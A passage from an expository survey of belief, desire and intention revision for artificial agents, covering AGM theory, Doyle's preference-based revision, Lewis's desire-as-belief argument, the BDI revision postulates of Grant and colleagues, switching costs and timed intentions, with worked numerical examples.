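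Suppose the program believes that John is out (a), that the shower is running (b) and that the kettle is boiling (c). It then learns that neither the shower nor the kettle is ever on when John is out. It adds this new belief and can drop either a or both b and c. Doyle describes two ways to measure the change. One treats a change as smaller than another only if the beliefs it alters are a proper subset of those the other alters. The other counts the altered beliefs.

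| New state | Beliefs given up | Minimal by inclusion? | Minimal by count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | b, c | Yes | No |
| {b, c} | a | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | a, b, c | No | No |

Neither {a} nor {b, c} contains the other, so both changes are minimal under set inclusion and the program may make either. If changes are instead compared by the number of beliefs given up, giving up a is preferable because it removes one belief rather than two.

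Counting gives a definite answer, but one that depends on how the program stores its beliefs. If it had stored "the shower is running and the kettle is boiling" as a single item, the two options would tie. If it had stored "John is out" three times because three people told it so, it would keep that belief and give up the other two. A rumour could then survive just because many people repeated it. The AGM theory rules this out by ignoring wording, but Doyle's states can contain several attitudes with the same content.

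Inclusion and counting also treat all beliefs alike. Doyle complains that a program using them would discard an eternal truth as readily as a rumour.

### Letting preferences decide

In Doyle's remedy, *rational accommodation*, the agent uses its own preferences to decide what to give up. People trust Newton's laws more than a neighbour's gossip because of values they have learned, and a program could also prefer some beliefs to others.

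But a revision may change these preferences too. Suppose a handyman told John's program to leave a valve open in winter, and the program finds an instruction in the heater's manual to close it. The program currently values the handyman's word more than the manual. If it keeps his advice, it will continue to value his word more, but if it adopts the manual's advice, it will come to value the manual more.

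In *predicted* conservatism the program judges the options by its present preferences, so it keeps the handyman's advice. In *ratified* conservatism it may choose an option only if, by the preferences it would have afterwards, it would rank the result at least as high as the alternatives. Both options pass this test, because the program would approve of whichever one it chose.

Neither predicted conservatism nor ratification seems sufficient. A program that learns that the handyman often lies should reconsider its preference for his word, but under predicted conservatism it would use that preference to decide what to believe about him. Ratification doesn't protect the program from a source that persuades it to trust him or her above all others. And if each option would leave the program preferring the other, it can't ratify either.

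### Is this wishful thinking?

If an agent's preferences influence its beliefs, one might suspect it of believing what it would like to be true. Doyle's habit of packing his car on the assumption that it works is a good test. The assumption pays when pC exceeds c, where p is the probability that the car works, c the effort of packing and starting it, and C the effort of checking it. The benefit b of having a working car doesn't appear in this condition, although it does appear in the utilities that Doyle assigns:

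| | Car works | Car is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it works | b − c | −c − C |
| Doubt it | b − C | −C |

He gets b if the car works, whether or not he assumed it would, so b cancels out when he compares the two rows. If packing takes 2 minutes, checking takes 40 and the probability is 0.9, the assumption saves 34 minutes on average. This saving is the same whether he badly needs the car or could easily walk. Wanting the car to work therefore gives him no reason to assume that it does, so Doyle can answer the charge in this case.

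The answer fails if the belief is pleasant in itself. Suppose the comfort of believing that the car works is worth 5 minutes of effort to him. Assuming that it works is then worthwhile when pC + 5 exceeds c, which is true even if he is certain that the car is broken. Pascal's wager is similar, because Pascal expects a reward for believing in God and not only for being right. Doyle (1990) accepts that some beliefs can leave a person worse off, such as the belief that one's spouse is unfaithful. To prevent wishful thinking, a designer therefore has to restrict which preferences can affect beliefs, for example to those about effort and the harm mistakes cause.

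An agent guided by its preferences can also violate AGM. If someone asks it to drop a belief it never had, AGM requires it to change nothing, but it might drop an unrelated belief that it would rather not have. Doyle states that this can't happen if the agent always prefers having more beliefs, provided they are consistent. This preference has to be strict, but his definition also allows indifference, and an indifferent agent could drop beliefs for no reason. The agent must also break ties consistently. An agent that meets these conditions and whose beliefs are closed under logic always keeps one of the largest consistent sets of beliefs, so learning that it is raining makes it form opinions about unrelated matters, such as John's sister. This supports Doyle's view that more belief is not always better.

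### Is there a universal method?

People have many reasons for preferring one belief to another. One may be more recent, more specific, more probable or from a better source. Doyle asked whether a general method could combine such criteria into one ranking of the possible revisions, and set five conditions for it:

- It accepts any collection of quasi-orders and always produces a quasi-order.
- If some criterion prefers X to Y and none prefers Y to X, the overall ranking prefers X.
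- How it ranks X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- If any criterion compares X with Y, the overall ranking compares them too.

Majority voting shows how hard this is. Suppose the program has three possible revisions and three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | X | Y | Z |
| Source | Y | Z | X |
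| Specificity | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three criteria prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the combined preferences form a circle. Doyle adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences to prove that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) obtain the same result for default assumptions, such as whether Nixon was a pacifist. They also reject the suggestion that an agent should suspend judgement whenever its criteria conflict. A donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay will starve if it refuses to choose between nearby hay and distant apples. But choosing isn't always right either, since a parent whose two fighting children each blame the other shouldn't just believe one of them.

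The theorem is less discouraging for criteria than for voters, because letting one voter decide everything would be unfair, while a program can always trust the better source without wronging anyone. Doyle objects that no known criterion covers every case, and that it is inflexible to rank the criteria, as Alice did when she compared houses first on cost and then on quality.

This method has a more serious problem if the criteria are incomplete. Suppose the top criterion ranks B above A but doesn't rank either against C, while the next criterion ranks A above C and C above B. The program then ranks B above A by the top criterion, and A above C and C above B by the next, so its ranking is circular. The method avoids this problem if every criterion ranks all the options, with ties where necessary. A designer with incomplete criteria would have to fill the gaps first.

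Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, find that the AGM theory of belief change requires a preference structure but offers limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. They also stress the amount of computation involved, since AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as checking whether a formula is true under every assignment of truth values. They nevertheless think that the theory of revising stored lists of beliefs is mature enough to use in real agents, and that designers could learn from the programs of the 1970s and 1980s.

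### Changing the ranking itself

The six postulates determine what an agent may believe after one revision, but not how it should rank the worlds afterwards, and the agent needs a new ranking before it can revise again. Lorini gives an agent separate rankings of worlds by plausibility and by desirability, and defines a *radical* and a *conservative* change for each.

In a radical change of belief, all the worlds where the new information is true move above all the others. In a conservative change, only the most plausible of these worlds move to the top. Worlds otherwise keep their old order. Suppose the program learns that it is raining:

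| Plausibility | Before | After a conservative change | After a radical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Dry, John out | Rain, John out | Rain, John out |
| Second | Dry, John in | Dry, John out | Rain, John in |
| Third | Rain, John out | Dry, John in | Dry, John out |
| Lowest | Rain, John in | Rain, John in | Dry, John in |

Both programs now believe that it is raining and that John is out. If they then learn that John is in, the radical program still believes that it is raining. The conservative program goes back to believing that it is dry, because the most plausible world with John at home is a dry one. That seems wrong if John's whereabouts are no evidence about the weather.

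*Iterated belief revision* (2025) calls the conservative method *natural* revision and the radical one *lexicographic* revision, and describes *restrained* revision as a compromise. Restrained revision moves the same worlds to the top as natural revision, but elsewhere it also favours the new information just enough to break ties. It wouldn't help here, since no two worlds were tied. The drawback of radical revision is that one mistaken message outweighs everything the program believed before.

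A program may also have to track what other agents believe. If it learns that John is out, it shouldn't assume that his sister has learned this too. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the AGM postulates to models of several agents' beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs. They prove that one simple method satisfies all of the extended postulates. This method generalises keeping only what the largest consistent sets have in common, which for a single agent means forgetting nearly everything. The method also satisfies all but one of their extended postulates for repeated revision, and they discuss why it is hard to find one that satisfies all of them.

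### Changing desires

Lorini's agent believes whatever is true in all its most plausible worlds. It desires whatever is false in all its least desirable worlds, and *strongly* desires something if every world where it is true is more desirable than every world where it is false. A radical change of desire moves all the worlds where the newly desired thing is true above all the others. A conservative change moves only the worst worlds where it is false to the bottom.

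In Lorini's example, two self-driving cars meet at a crossroads. Each strongly desires not to lose time and not to collide. The first car might rank the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

- It goes and the other car waits.
- It waits, whether or not the other car goes.
- They collide, and both lose time.

The agent then learns that the other car is an ambulance. If it radically changes its desires in favour of the ambulance losing no time, its best outcome is to wait while the ambulance goes. It still desires not to lose time itself, but no longer strongly.

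A conservative change would have no effect. The worst outcome in which the ambulance loses time is the collision, which already ranked lowest, so the car would still prefer to go first. By Lorini's definition, the car already desired that the ambulance lose no time, since this is false in a collision. Desires in this sense are very weak. An agent that desires fresh air also desires fresh air and a burglary, because that combination is false in any world without fresh air.

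The radical change is too strong because it ranks every outcome in which the ambulance isn't delayed above every outcome in which it is. The first car would therefore rather drive into a wall to clear the way than delay the ambulance by a second.

One could also describe the case without changing the ranking by desirability. Suppose the worlds specify whether the other car is an ambulance, and the first car has always ranked letting ambulances through above going first. When it learns that this one is an ambulance, only its ranking by plausibility has to change. Lorini also defines a *realistic* preference, which compares only the most plausible worlds, and this preference would now favour waiting. That seems a better account of most cases where people say that new information changed what they want. An agent needs to change its ranking by desirability when it comes to care about something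 new, such as when John first tells his program that he minds noise.

Lorini assumes that the two rankings are independent, so that a rational agent doesn't believe things because it wants them. He also suggests how to model a wishful thinker, who believes whatever she strongly desires unless she believes the opposite. He requires her most plausible worlds to be all among the best or all among the worst, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose she would most like a parcel to arrive today, would accept tomorrow, and would hate it never to arrive. If she expects it tomorrow, she fits the description but doesn't meet his requirement. For finitely many worlds, she fits the description exactly when her most plausible worlds are all equally desirable. A thorough pessimist, who believes the opposite of everything she strongly desires, can fit it too, so the description doesn't distinguish wishful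 thinking from its opposite.

### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

If learning facts can change what people want, perhaps a desire is just a belief about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 that this can't be right. He considered the view that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good:

D(A) = P(g)

Here D(A) is the desirability of A on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is the proposition that A would be good.

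A small example shows the difficulty. Ann is wondering whether she will take a job abroad (A) and whether taking it would be good (g). She gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so P(g) is 1/2, and on this view D(A) is also 1/2. A friend who knows both answers tells her only that at least one of A and g is true. This rules out the case in which both are false. The other three cases now have a probability of 1/3 each, and g is true in two of them, so P(g) rises to 2/3.

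But D(A) stays at 1/2. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true. The friend's news ruled out none of these and left their relative probabilities the same. Ann's desire and belief were equal before she heard the news, but now they differ. Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, they can't stay equal through every rational change of belief. *Desire Expectation Invariance* notes that John Collins found a similar conflict in 1988 for beliefs without degrees, using plausible conditions on how such beliefs should change.

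Philosophers have tried to escape this result in several ways. Lewis's argument relies on *invariance*, the assumption that the desirability of a proposition doesn't depend on whether it is true. Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that this conflicts with other assumptions of decision theory, and Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also argues that Lewis's argument rests on a false assumption. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that one could adopt a form of causal decision theory, or reply that the argument applies only to extremely idealised agents. According to *Desire beyond belief*, the result can be avoided if what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind. "Taking the job would be good" might then express a different proposition after Ann hears the news.

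Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers the simplest answer, which is that people should desire things according to their *expected* goodness. In Ann's case, this is the probability that taking the job would be good *if* she takes it:

D(A) = P(g | A)

This ratio is (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2 before the news and (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 afterwards. Broome thinks both sides of the dispute can accept this.

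A program could therefore calculate the strength of its desires from its beliefs about goodness, but it would have to use the conditional probability. If it used P(g) instead, the friend's message would make the job seem more attractive, even though the message contains no information about how good the job would be if Ann took it.

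## How can values and costs decide which intentions to keep?

When an agent's beliefs or desires change, its intentions may no longer suit them. If John's program learns that no shop can deliver milk, it should stop intending to order some. Often the old intentions would still work, but the change makes something else more attractive. In *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, by Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), the agent handles both cases by comparing whole sets of intentions. It subtracts the cost of each set from the value of what that set would achieve, and adopts a set with the highest result.

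### Recipes, values and costs

An intention in this model is a *recipe*, a pair made up of an action and its result, such as taking a taxi and being at the airport. The agent's state has five parts:

- B, its beliefs, which are closed under logic
- D, a finite set of desires
- I, the recipes it intends to carry out
- v, a function that gives every set of desires a value
- c, a function that gives sets of actions a cost

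Values are assigned to sets of desires and costs to sets of actions because desires and actions interact. A good meal is worth less to someone who has just eaten, and two actions may cost less together than separately. Horty and Pollack (2001), in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans*, also argued against evaluating options in isolation. If one set of desires entails another, it must be worth at least as much as the other, and adding an action to a set can't lower the set's cost.

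The benefit of a set of intentions is the value of the desires it would fulfil minus the cost of its actions:

ben(I) = v({d ∈ D : B + goals(I) entails d}) − c(actions(I))

Here goals(I) contains the intended results, and B + goals(I) is what the agent would believe after an AGM revision by those results. A rational agent meets five conditions:

- **A1:** Its beliefs are consistent.
- **A2:** For each intention, it believes that it can perform the action and that the action will bring about the result.
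- **A3:** The intended results are consistent with each other.
- **A4:** It doesn't already believe any of the intended results.
- **A5:** No other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a higher benefit.

A4 resembles the condition that Herzig and Longin preferred, so someone who can't remember whether she locked the door may intend that it be locked. A2 is strict, and under A2 nobody can intend to catch a train that may have been cancelled. The formula also doesn't include the probability that an action will fail.

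A3 is weaker than it looks, because it compares the intended results only with each other. Suppose a woman could fly to London or Rome this evening but believes she can't be in both cities tonight. Each recipe works on its own, and "in London tonight" doesn't logically contradict "in Rome tonight", so she may intend both trips. The formula even counts both trips, because revising her beliefs by the two results removes her belief that they conflict. Bratman requires that an agent be able to carry out all its intentions in a world where its beliefs are true, which would rule this out. In this model, the designer has to build such conflicts into the cost function, for example by giving the two flights together an infinite cost.

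### From Paris to London

In Grant and colleagues' running example, a man in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London, to not be hungry, and to have a good meal. Being in London is worth 1,000 to him on its own, 1,035 if he also isn't hungry, 1,060 if he has a good meal but is hungry in the meantime, and 1,100 if he gets all three.

The flight costs 500. He can reach the airport by bus for 20 or by taxi for 50, and the taxi would get him there early enough for a good meal. That meal costs 50 on its own, but the taxi and the meal together cost 90. A take-away or a meal at home costs 20 and stops him being hungry, but isn't a good meal.

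At first he intends to take the taxi, eat at the airport and fly, which has a benefit of 1,100 − 590 = 510. Then his colleague rings and promises to take him to a fine restaurant when he arrives. He now expects a good meal in London whatever he does beforehand.

| Plan | Cost | Benefit before the call | Benefit after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, airport meal, flight | 590 | 510 | 510 |
| Bus, take-away, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
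| Bus, meal at home, flight | 540 | 495 | 560 |
| Bus, flight | 520 | 480 | 540 |

The call makes all three cheaper plans better than the taxi plan, although the taxi plan gets no worse. A5 requires the traveller to switch to one of the two plans with a benefit of 560.

When several sets have the highest benefit, the agent should choose the one nearest to its old intentions. The nearest set is the one that shares the most intentions with the old set or, if there is still a tie, the one with the fewest intentions. This rule can't decide between the traveller's two new plans, because both share only the flight with the old plan and both contain three intentions. Grant and colleagues assume that he picks the take-away.

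*Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) avoids arbitrary choices of this kind. Suppose two people each intend to do a job and learn that exactly one of them should. The method returns both repairs, "only the first" and "only the second", as alternatives. Similarly, the traveller could settle on the bus and the flight and decide later where to eat.

The example also needs propositions about particular times to work as described. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The traveller believes that he isn't at the airport, so he already believes "if I am at the airport, I am in London". This conditional is the intended result of his flight, but under A4 he can't intend it because he already believes it. He also believes that he isn't in London, so he already believes "if I am in London, I have a good meal" and learns nothing new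 from the call. Both problems disappear if the propositions include times, such as being at the airport at noon and in London at three.

### Adding and removing attitudes

Grant and colleagues give a list of postulates for each kind of change. When the agent adds a belief, it revises its belief set B and then chooses, from the best sets of intentions, the one nearest to its current set. Its desires, values and costs stay the same.

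Adding a desire takes more information, because the agent needs a value for every set of desires that includes the new one. The traveller remembers that his son's birthday is tomorrow and now wants a present for him. He already has three desires, so he needs eight new values. A tenth desire would need 512, so a designer would have to calculate the values with a formula instead of listing them. The new desire doesn't change the traveller's intentions yet, because he doesn't believe that he can buy a present.

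An intention can also come from outside, as when someone instructs the agent. The agent first drops any intention whose result the new one would also achieve. It can then make room for the new intention in four ways, and whoever gives the instruction must specify which. Each example starts from the bus, the take-away and the flight.

| What the agent changes | Instruction | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
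| Intentions only | His wife asks him to eat at home | 560 |
| Beliefs | His wife asks him to buy a present at the airport | 580 |
| Costs | His boss tells him to take a taxi | 580 |
| Desires | His boss tells him to ring a customer | 1,610 |

The first way works only if the new set is exactly as good as the old one. In the second, the traveller infers from his wife's request that he can buy a present at the airport. If he had believed he already had one, he would give up that belief too. The present is worth 50 and costs 30, so he gains 20. If it cost 60, he would refuse, because A5 still applies.

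In the third way, he sets the cost of the taxi to zero, as though his company were paying. This can fail when the new intention conflicts with a valuable one, although Grant and colleagues state that it always works if the agent believes that the action would succeed and doesn't yet believe the result. Suppose John's program doesn't know whether the window is open and intends to shut it, for a benefit of 9. John's sister tells the program to open the window, which has no value for the program. A3 doesn't allow it to intend both. Even if opening the window is free, its benefit is 0, so A5 still requires the program to shut the window.

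Setting an action's cost to zero can also erase information, because the new cost of any set containing that action is the old cost of the set without it. If the woman with the two flights makes the Rome flight free, taking both costs only what the London flight costs. This removes the infinite cost that recorded the conflict, so she may intend to take both.

In the fourth way, the agent adopts the new result as a desire and values it as much as all its other desires combined, so the meeting with the customer is worth 1,100 to the traveller. This is harmless while he can do everything. But if he had to make the call during the flight, the call alone would have a benefit of 1,100 − 50 = 1,050 and the trip only 560, so he would cancel the trip even though his boss asked only for a phone call. Grant and colleagues accept that the figure is arbitrary. A designer could instead choose the smallest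 value that makes the new intention worthwhile, or ask the boss how much the call matters.

Removing a belief or desire can also change which intentions the traveller keeps. If bad weather stops the flights, he gives up the belief that he can fly to London, and his best remaining plan is to eat at home or get a take-away, for a benefit of 35 − 20 = 15. He makes the same choice if he no longer wants to go to London.

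An agent asked to drop an intention can either replace it with an equally good one or give up the belief that the action would work. The second method treats a lack of permission as a lack of ability. For example, a traveller whose boss tells him not to fly would stop believing that he could fly, so he could not tell a friend whether the flight was available.

### How hard is it to find the best intentions?

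Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent's intentions could be improved is NP-complete for beliefs in propositional logic, even if each belief revision takes only one step. They show that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In their proof, each clause of the formula becomes a desire, and the agent gets a value of 1 only if it fulfils all of them. For each variable, one action makes it true and another makes it false, and performing both costs 1. The agent can do better than having no intentions only if some consistent choice of truth values satisfies every clause. Checking that a set of intentions is already the best is co-NP-complete.

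A designer might also ask which intentions belong to *every* best set, since the agent could rely on those before settling the rest. Grant and colleagues state that deciding this is co-NP-hard, but their printed proof shows NP-hardness. Their claim is still true, and one can prove it by adding a fallback intention that has a benefit of 1 and is too costly to combine with anything else, and raising the value of satisfying all the clauses to 2, with a matching penalty for inconsistent choices. The fallback then belongs to every best set exactly when the formula can't be satisfied.

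The simplest algorithm checks every subset of the recipes that the agent believes it can carry out. The traveller starts with seven recipes, which give 128 subsets, but thirty recipes would give more than a billion. A designer cannot safely rule out subsets in advance, because any of them might become the right set of intentions after a change of belief. Grant and colleagues describe an agent with only two recipes for which four different changes of belief lead to the four possible sets of intentions.

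Finding the best set of intentions is difficult because intentions interact. If each action served a single desire and all values and costs added up, the agent could consider each intention separately and keep those whose value exceeds their cost. A designer can therefore save a lot of computation by dividing the agent's tasks into groups that hardly affect each other. But an agent that searches for the best set after every piece of news still does the reasoning that Bratman and colleagues wanted plans to save.

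### Is this still commitment?

Before the colleague rang, the taxi plan was better than the bus and take-away by 15. If the taxi fare had risen by 16, the traveller would have had to switch to the bus, and then switch back if the fare fell again. Under A5, an agent's existing intentions matter only when there is a tie, so it must drop them whenever another set is even slightly better.

The walker who chose the coast path over an equally good path in the hills has a reason to stay with it, and the nearness rule accounts for that. But in Bratman's view, as Millgram describes it, giving up an adopted plan requires a special reason, and a saving of one euro doesn't seem to be one. People don't behave like the traveller either. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, found that people often stick with a plan despite setbacks, though this doesn't show that they are right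 to.

Grant and colleagues place their account of intentions between Pollack's, in which an agent seldom reconsiders them, and the continual optimising of decision theory. Their account seems much closer to decision theory. Their reasons for the nearness rule suggest that the rule is too weak. They argue that a small change takes less effort and makes the agent easier for others to predict. If these advantages matter, they should sometimes outweigh a small gain in benefit, but the model uses nearness only to break ties.

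A *switching cost* would correct this. Suppose the agent pays a price s for every intention it drops or adds, and chooses the set I′ with the highest value of:

ben(I′) − s × (number of intentions dropped or added)

To switch from the taxi plan to the bus and take-away, the traveller drops two intentions and adds two. He gains 560 − 510 = 50, so he should switch if s is below 12.5 and keep the taxi plan if it is above. A2 still applies, so he must change his plans if they become impossible.

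When switching plans has a cost, what an agent should do depends on its history. Grant and colleagues prove that two rational agents with the same beliefs, desires, values and costs always have intentions with the same benefit, but this is no longer true if s is 15. The traveller who had planned to take the taxi keeps a plan with a benefit of 510, while someone who starts planning after the call chooses one with a benefit of 560. This seems the right result for a theory that treats intention as a separate attitude, because the two people differ only in what they had already decided.

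Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when such a price justifies keeping a worse plan. The agent can repair a damaged plan, make a new one or give up. Let L be how much worse the repaired plan is than a new one, and let r and p be the costs of repairing and replanning. If replanning changes m more actions than repairing, then repairing is at least as good when:

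s ≥ (L + r − p) / m

If replanning has no cost and changes carry no penalty, an agent for which every repair has some cost should replan at every disturbance. Much the same is true of the agent of Grant and colleagues, because their formula includes no cost for deliberating or changing plans. Tewari proposes that designers set a penalty for changes that reflects how much other people and systems rely on the plan. In experiments by Fox and colleagues that Tewari cites, replanning changed far more of the plans' first-step actions than repair did, 66% compared with 8.9%.

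When disturbances keep coming, the agent may do best to keep a plan it would never choose afresh, and revise it only once it has become bad enough. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan a little more awkward to run, so after enough repairs the agent should start again. Whether real plans deteriorate like this is an empirical question, and a good repair might simplify a plan.

A switching cost makes plans more stable but doesn't save any thinking, because the agent must still find the best alternative before deciding whether to switch. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani separates when to reconsider from how to revise. He proposes that an agent reconsider only when a check that takes almost no computation shows that a rival option is valuable enough in some respect.

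For example, the traveller could compare only what he would spend on transport and food, and reconsider if a rival plan would save him at least 40. The bus and a take-away cost 40 and the taxi and airport meal 90, so he would reconsider after the call and find the better plan. He would also have reconsidered before the call, when the saving was the same, and found that the taxi plan was still best. A quick test will sometimes waste effort like this. If it always predicted the result of deliberating, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

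### What counts as the same intention?

Both the nearness rule and a fixed penalty per change depend on how the designer divides up the agent's intentions. Suppose John's program intends to cook dinner, wash his shirts and wash his towels. It then learns that it has time for either the cooking or all the washing, but not both, and the two options are equally beneficial. The nearness rule favours the washing, because that keeps two intentions instead of one. If the designer had stored the dinner as separate intentions to make soup, salad and bread, the rule would favour the cooking, by three intentions to two. Doyle's method of counting altered beliefs had the same weakness. A designer could instead weight each intention by how much trouble dropping it would cause.

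Counting also ignores how intentions depend on one another. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, describes a program that searches for a hotel, filters the results by location and then filters them by rating. If the user then asks for somewhere near the airport, the program has to run the rating filter again, even though the user still wants the same rating, because it had applied the filter to hotels in the wrong area. An agent that compared the two plans step by step would wrongly count this step as already done.

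Leask, in *GROVE*, objects that the model of Grant and colleagues treats every action as indivisible. The agent can't revise part of an intention, and the model can't represent progress or an action failing halfway. Leask's agents instead compare complete sequences of actions that interleave their plans. Suppose a café robot has orders for a coffee and a tea, and has just picked up a cup when the customer cancels the coffee. It should use the cup for the tea instead of putting it down and starting again. The agent still chooses the continuation it most prefers, so already intending something doesn't count in its favour. But an agent halfway through a task will often finish it, because the remaining half takes less work than starting something else.

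### Revising intentions without numbers

Programmers often can't supply values and costs. *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) instead uses three preferences in a fixed order. The agent first prefers intentions that would succeed in more of the circumstances it might meet. It then prefers to keep as many of its main goals as possible, and finally to change its means of achieving them as little as possible.

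In one example, an agent has 1,700 dollars and intends to buy a laptop and a printer. The printer costs between 300 and 500 dollars. The agent has chosen a Sony laptop from a shop, which may cost up to 1,700, so it might not be able to afford both. It can keep both goals by changing the laptop instead of dropping a purchase. A Lenovo from a shop costs at most 1,000 and a laptop from the web at most 800, so either would leave enough for the printer. The agent chooses the Lenovo because it can then keep its plan to buy from a shop. With only 1,400 dollars, it would have to buy on the web.

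The fixed order makes this agent very cautious. If the Sony were the only laptop, and buying it with the printer went over budget only in some rare circumstance, the agent would still drop one of them. Shapiro and colleagues note that a designer could put the number of goals first, making a bolder agent that keeps both intentions despite the risk of going over budget. Neither order accounts for how likely the bad case is or how much each goal matters, so the agent would be as willing to drop the laptop as the printer.

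These agents are more committed to their intentions than Grant and colleagues' agents are. If an agent's intentions would succeed in all circumstances, the three preferences always favour keeping them unchanged. An agent that had settled on the Lenovo would therefore still buy it as planned, even if the same laptop went on sale elsewhere at half the price.

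## How can beliefs and scheduled intentions be revised together?

Some intentions conflict only because of when the agent plans to carry them out. A robot can shop and clean on the same afternoon, but it can't do both at two o'clock. Grant and colleagues work out which actions are worth their cost without scheduling them. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) starts from a timetable. Its example is a household robot called Bobby, in three versions. The first drops each task as soon as someone gives it another, so it never comes back with the beer it was sent to fetch. The second puts everything off until the last moment and reaches the shop just after closing time. The third keeps to a timetable but can't change it. At noon it starts cleaning the house, which takes three hours, so it misses its two o'clock shopping trip and has nothing to cook for dinner.

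### Two databases

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist, proposed in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009) that we treat this as a problem of managing databases. A planner decides what to do. One database stores its beliefs and another its intentions, and together they have to stay consistent. The theory treats the planner as a black box that sends new beliefs and intentions to the databases. van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)*, list Shoham's three conditions:

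- If one intended action directly follows another, the results of the first must not conflict with the preconditions of the second.
- An agent that intends an action must not believe that its preconditions are false.
- An agent that intends an action believes that its results will follow.

The second and third conditions treat preconditions and results differently. If Bobby intends to buy food, it must not believe it lacks the money, but it needn't believe it has enough. It does believe it will have food afterwards, so it can start planning dinner. Shoham calls this an optimistic stance and thinks it fits how planners work. He and two collaborators later developed the ideas into Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

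Optimism causes trouble if the planner treats its predictions as facts, as McDermott's hero does when he drops his plan to rescue Nell. In 2007 Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge separated *strong* beliefs, which don't depend on what the agent will do, from *weak* beliefs, which assume that it will carry out its intentions. With this distinction, the hero keeps his plan, because he has only a weak belief that Nell will be safe and still has a strong belief that the train will hit her if nobody acts. A planner needs strong beliefs to judge whether a plan is still needed, and weak beliefs to work out what it can do next.

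Van der Hoek and colleagues also proposed ways to revise intentions together with beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon had shown that, for beliefs alone, a set of postulates corresponds to a ranking of possibilities. Van Zee and colleagues set out to show this for beliefs and intentions together, which van der Hoek and colleagues had not tried to do.

### When does a plan fit the agent's beliefs?

In their theory, time moves in steps numbered from 0. An intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do action a at time t, and the agent can have at most one intention for each step. Its strong beliefs describe a tree of possible futures, much like Rao and Georgeff's trees, in which each step along a branch is an action with a fixed result. For example, Bobby might strongly believe that it could buy food at time 0, or that it will be raining at time 2 whatever it does. Its weak beliefs are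 everything that follows once it adds its intentions:

WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)_t : (a, t) ∈ I})

Here SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions, do(a)_t means that the agent does a at time t, and Cn is the set of logical consequences. If Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, it weakly believes that it will have food by time 1. It also weakly believes that it won't buy cleaning equipment at time 1, because it can do only one thing at a time.

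The theory also needs a test of whether the intentions fit the strong beliefs. In 2010 Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham required a possible future in which the preconditions of all the intended actions are true. This test is too weak. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 1, but has enough money for only one of them. In the future where it does nothing at time 0, both preconditions are true, because it can afford food at time 0 and, not having bought any, can still afford equipment at time 1.

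Van Zee and Doder solved this by giving whole sequences of actions their own preconditions. The statement pre(food, equip)₀ means that at time 0 Bobby is in a position to buy food and then equipment. The later theory uses the same idea to define *coherence*:

Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ pre(a₁, …, aₙ)_s

The sequence contains one action for every step from the first intention, at time s, to the last. Where the agent has an intention for a step, the sequence must include that action. The symbol ⋁ means "or", and covers every way of filling the remaining steps. The symbol ◇₀ means "it is possible at time 0 that". Suppose an agent has only two actions, a and b, and intends a at time 1 and b at time 3. It could do either action at time 2, so:

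Cohere(I) = ◇₀ (pre(a, a, b)₁ ∨ pre(a, b, b)₁)

The agent's intentions are coherent with its strong beliefs if those beliefs are consistent with Cohere(I). The agent needn't believe that its plan will work, or even that it can work. An agent that doesn't know whether the shop is open can therefore intend to buy milk there, which Rao and Georgeff's strong realism ruled out.

Coherent intentions always give consistent weak beliefs, but incoherent intentions can too. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, but strongly believes that the joint precondition, pre(food, equip)₀, is false. It weakly believes that it will buy both. These beliefs are consistent because, in this logic, a true precondition is sufficient but not necessary for an action to be possible. For instance, the shop might give Bobby credit. The intentions are still incoherent, because Bobby's strong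 beliefs rule out the joint precondition.

The example works only if Bobby's strong belief is about the precondition. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate the example with a tree in which no branch contains both purchases. If Bobby strongly believed that it could never make both, adding the two intentions would contradict that belief, and its weak beliefs would also be inconsistent.

### Beliefs first, then intentions

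The databases receive a new strong belief φ and a new intention i together, though either may be empty. Let ψ be a sentence that sums up the old strong beliefs. The revision has two steps:

(ψ, I) * (φ, i) = (ψ ∘ φ, I) ⊗ i

The operation ∘ revises the strong beliefs according to Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates and ignores the intentions, which prevents wishful thinking. The operation ⊗ then changes the intentions and leaves the strong beliefs alone. If ψ now stands for the revised beliefs and I′ for the new set of intentions, ⊗ must satisfy five postulates:

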